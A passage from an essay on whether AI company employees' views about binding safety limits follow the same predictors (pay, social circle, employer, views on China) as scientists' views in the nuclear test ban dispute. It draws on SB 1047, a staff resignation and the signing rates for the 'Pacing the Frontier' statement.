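The most confusing difference is that many AI employees chose their jobs because they were afraid of the technology. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote of devoting a career to AI safety because AI could go very badly for humanity. An employee's fear of AI therefore doesn't show that they are free of the company's influence. Cognitive capture might combine sincere fear with a belief that one's own company has to stay ahead. Some people who believe this may be right, as Bethe was when he hoped to do some good by staying around Los Alamos.

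### What the old predictors would lead one to expect

The test ban sample included only 22 people, and AI companies have faced few binding limits on their work. The expectations below are therefore hypotheses.

| Predictor in the test ban dispute | Hypothesis about AI companies | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the institution, and what a limit would cost it | Serving chief executives support distant or shared limits but resist binding ones that would stop their next model | Several back a law that would halt their own current training |
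| Pay | People favour stricter limits after they leave and sell their shares | Their views stay the same, or large shareholders support costly limits as often as other staff |
| Friends and mentors | Views cluster by team and social circle, even among people with similar jobs | Close colleagues disagree as often as strangers |
| Government experience | It makes little difference | Former officials consistently take one side |
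| Which laboratory | Companies differ at first, then grow more alike | The differences persist or widen |
| Distrust of the rival country | It is a poor guide | Earlier views on China closely predict later positions on limits |

The best early test of the hypothesis about chief executives was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it and said such rules should come from the federal government, while more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in support. That split between managers and staff fits the hypothesis. Anthropic's position fits less well, because after winning some amendments the company said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

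David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, fits the hypothesis about pay. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he resigned and then argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. But he may have resigned because he already held that view. Joe Carlsmith is a counterexample to the idea that people speak only after they leave. He discussed limits on AI capabilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* while working at Anthropic, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

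An estimated 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Mowshowitz quotes these estimates, which use staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic may attract worried people, its staff may have felt safer signing after their chief executive did, or the statement may have spread among friends. The percentages don't show which explanation is right. Mowshowitz also noticed that well-known people signed at a much higher rate than other staff. They probably own the most shares, so wealth did not stop them from supporting a statement that required them to give up nothing.

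So far, politics and fear of China seem to be poor predictors of who signs. Dean Ball, who had worked in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who had worked in Biden's, both signed. Zhao signed because he feared a reckless race with China. Dylan Moore of OpenAI also signed but did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors kept going.

Former AI company insiders may be less useful witnesses than former weapons scientists were in the test ban dispute. Bradbury could still speak with authority about nuclear weapons years after he left Los Alamos, whereas someone who leaves an AI company may know little about its best model within a year. Outside evaluators could make up for this, but only if the companies show them unreleased models and let them publish what they find.
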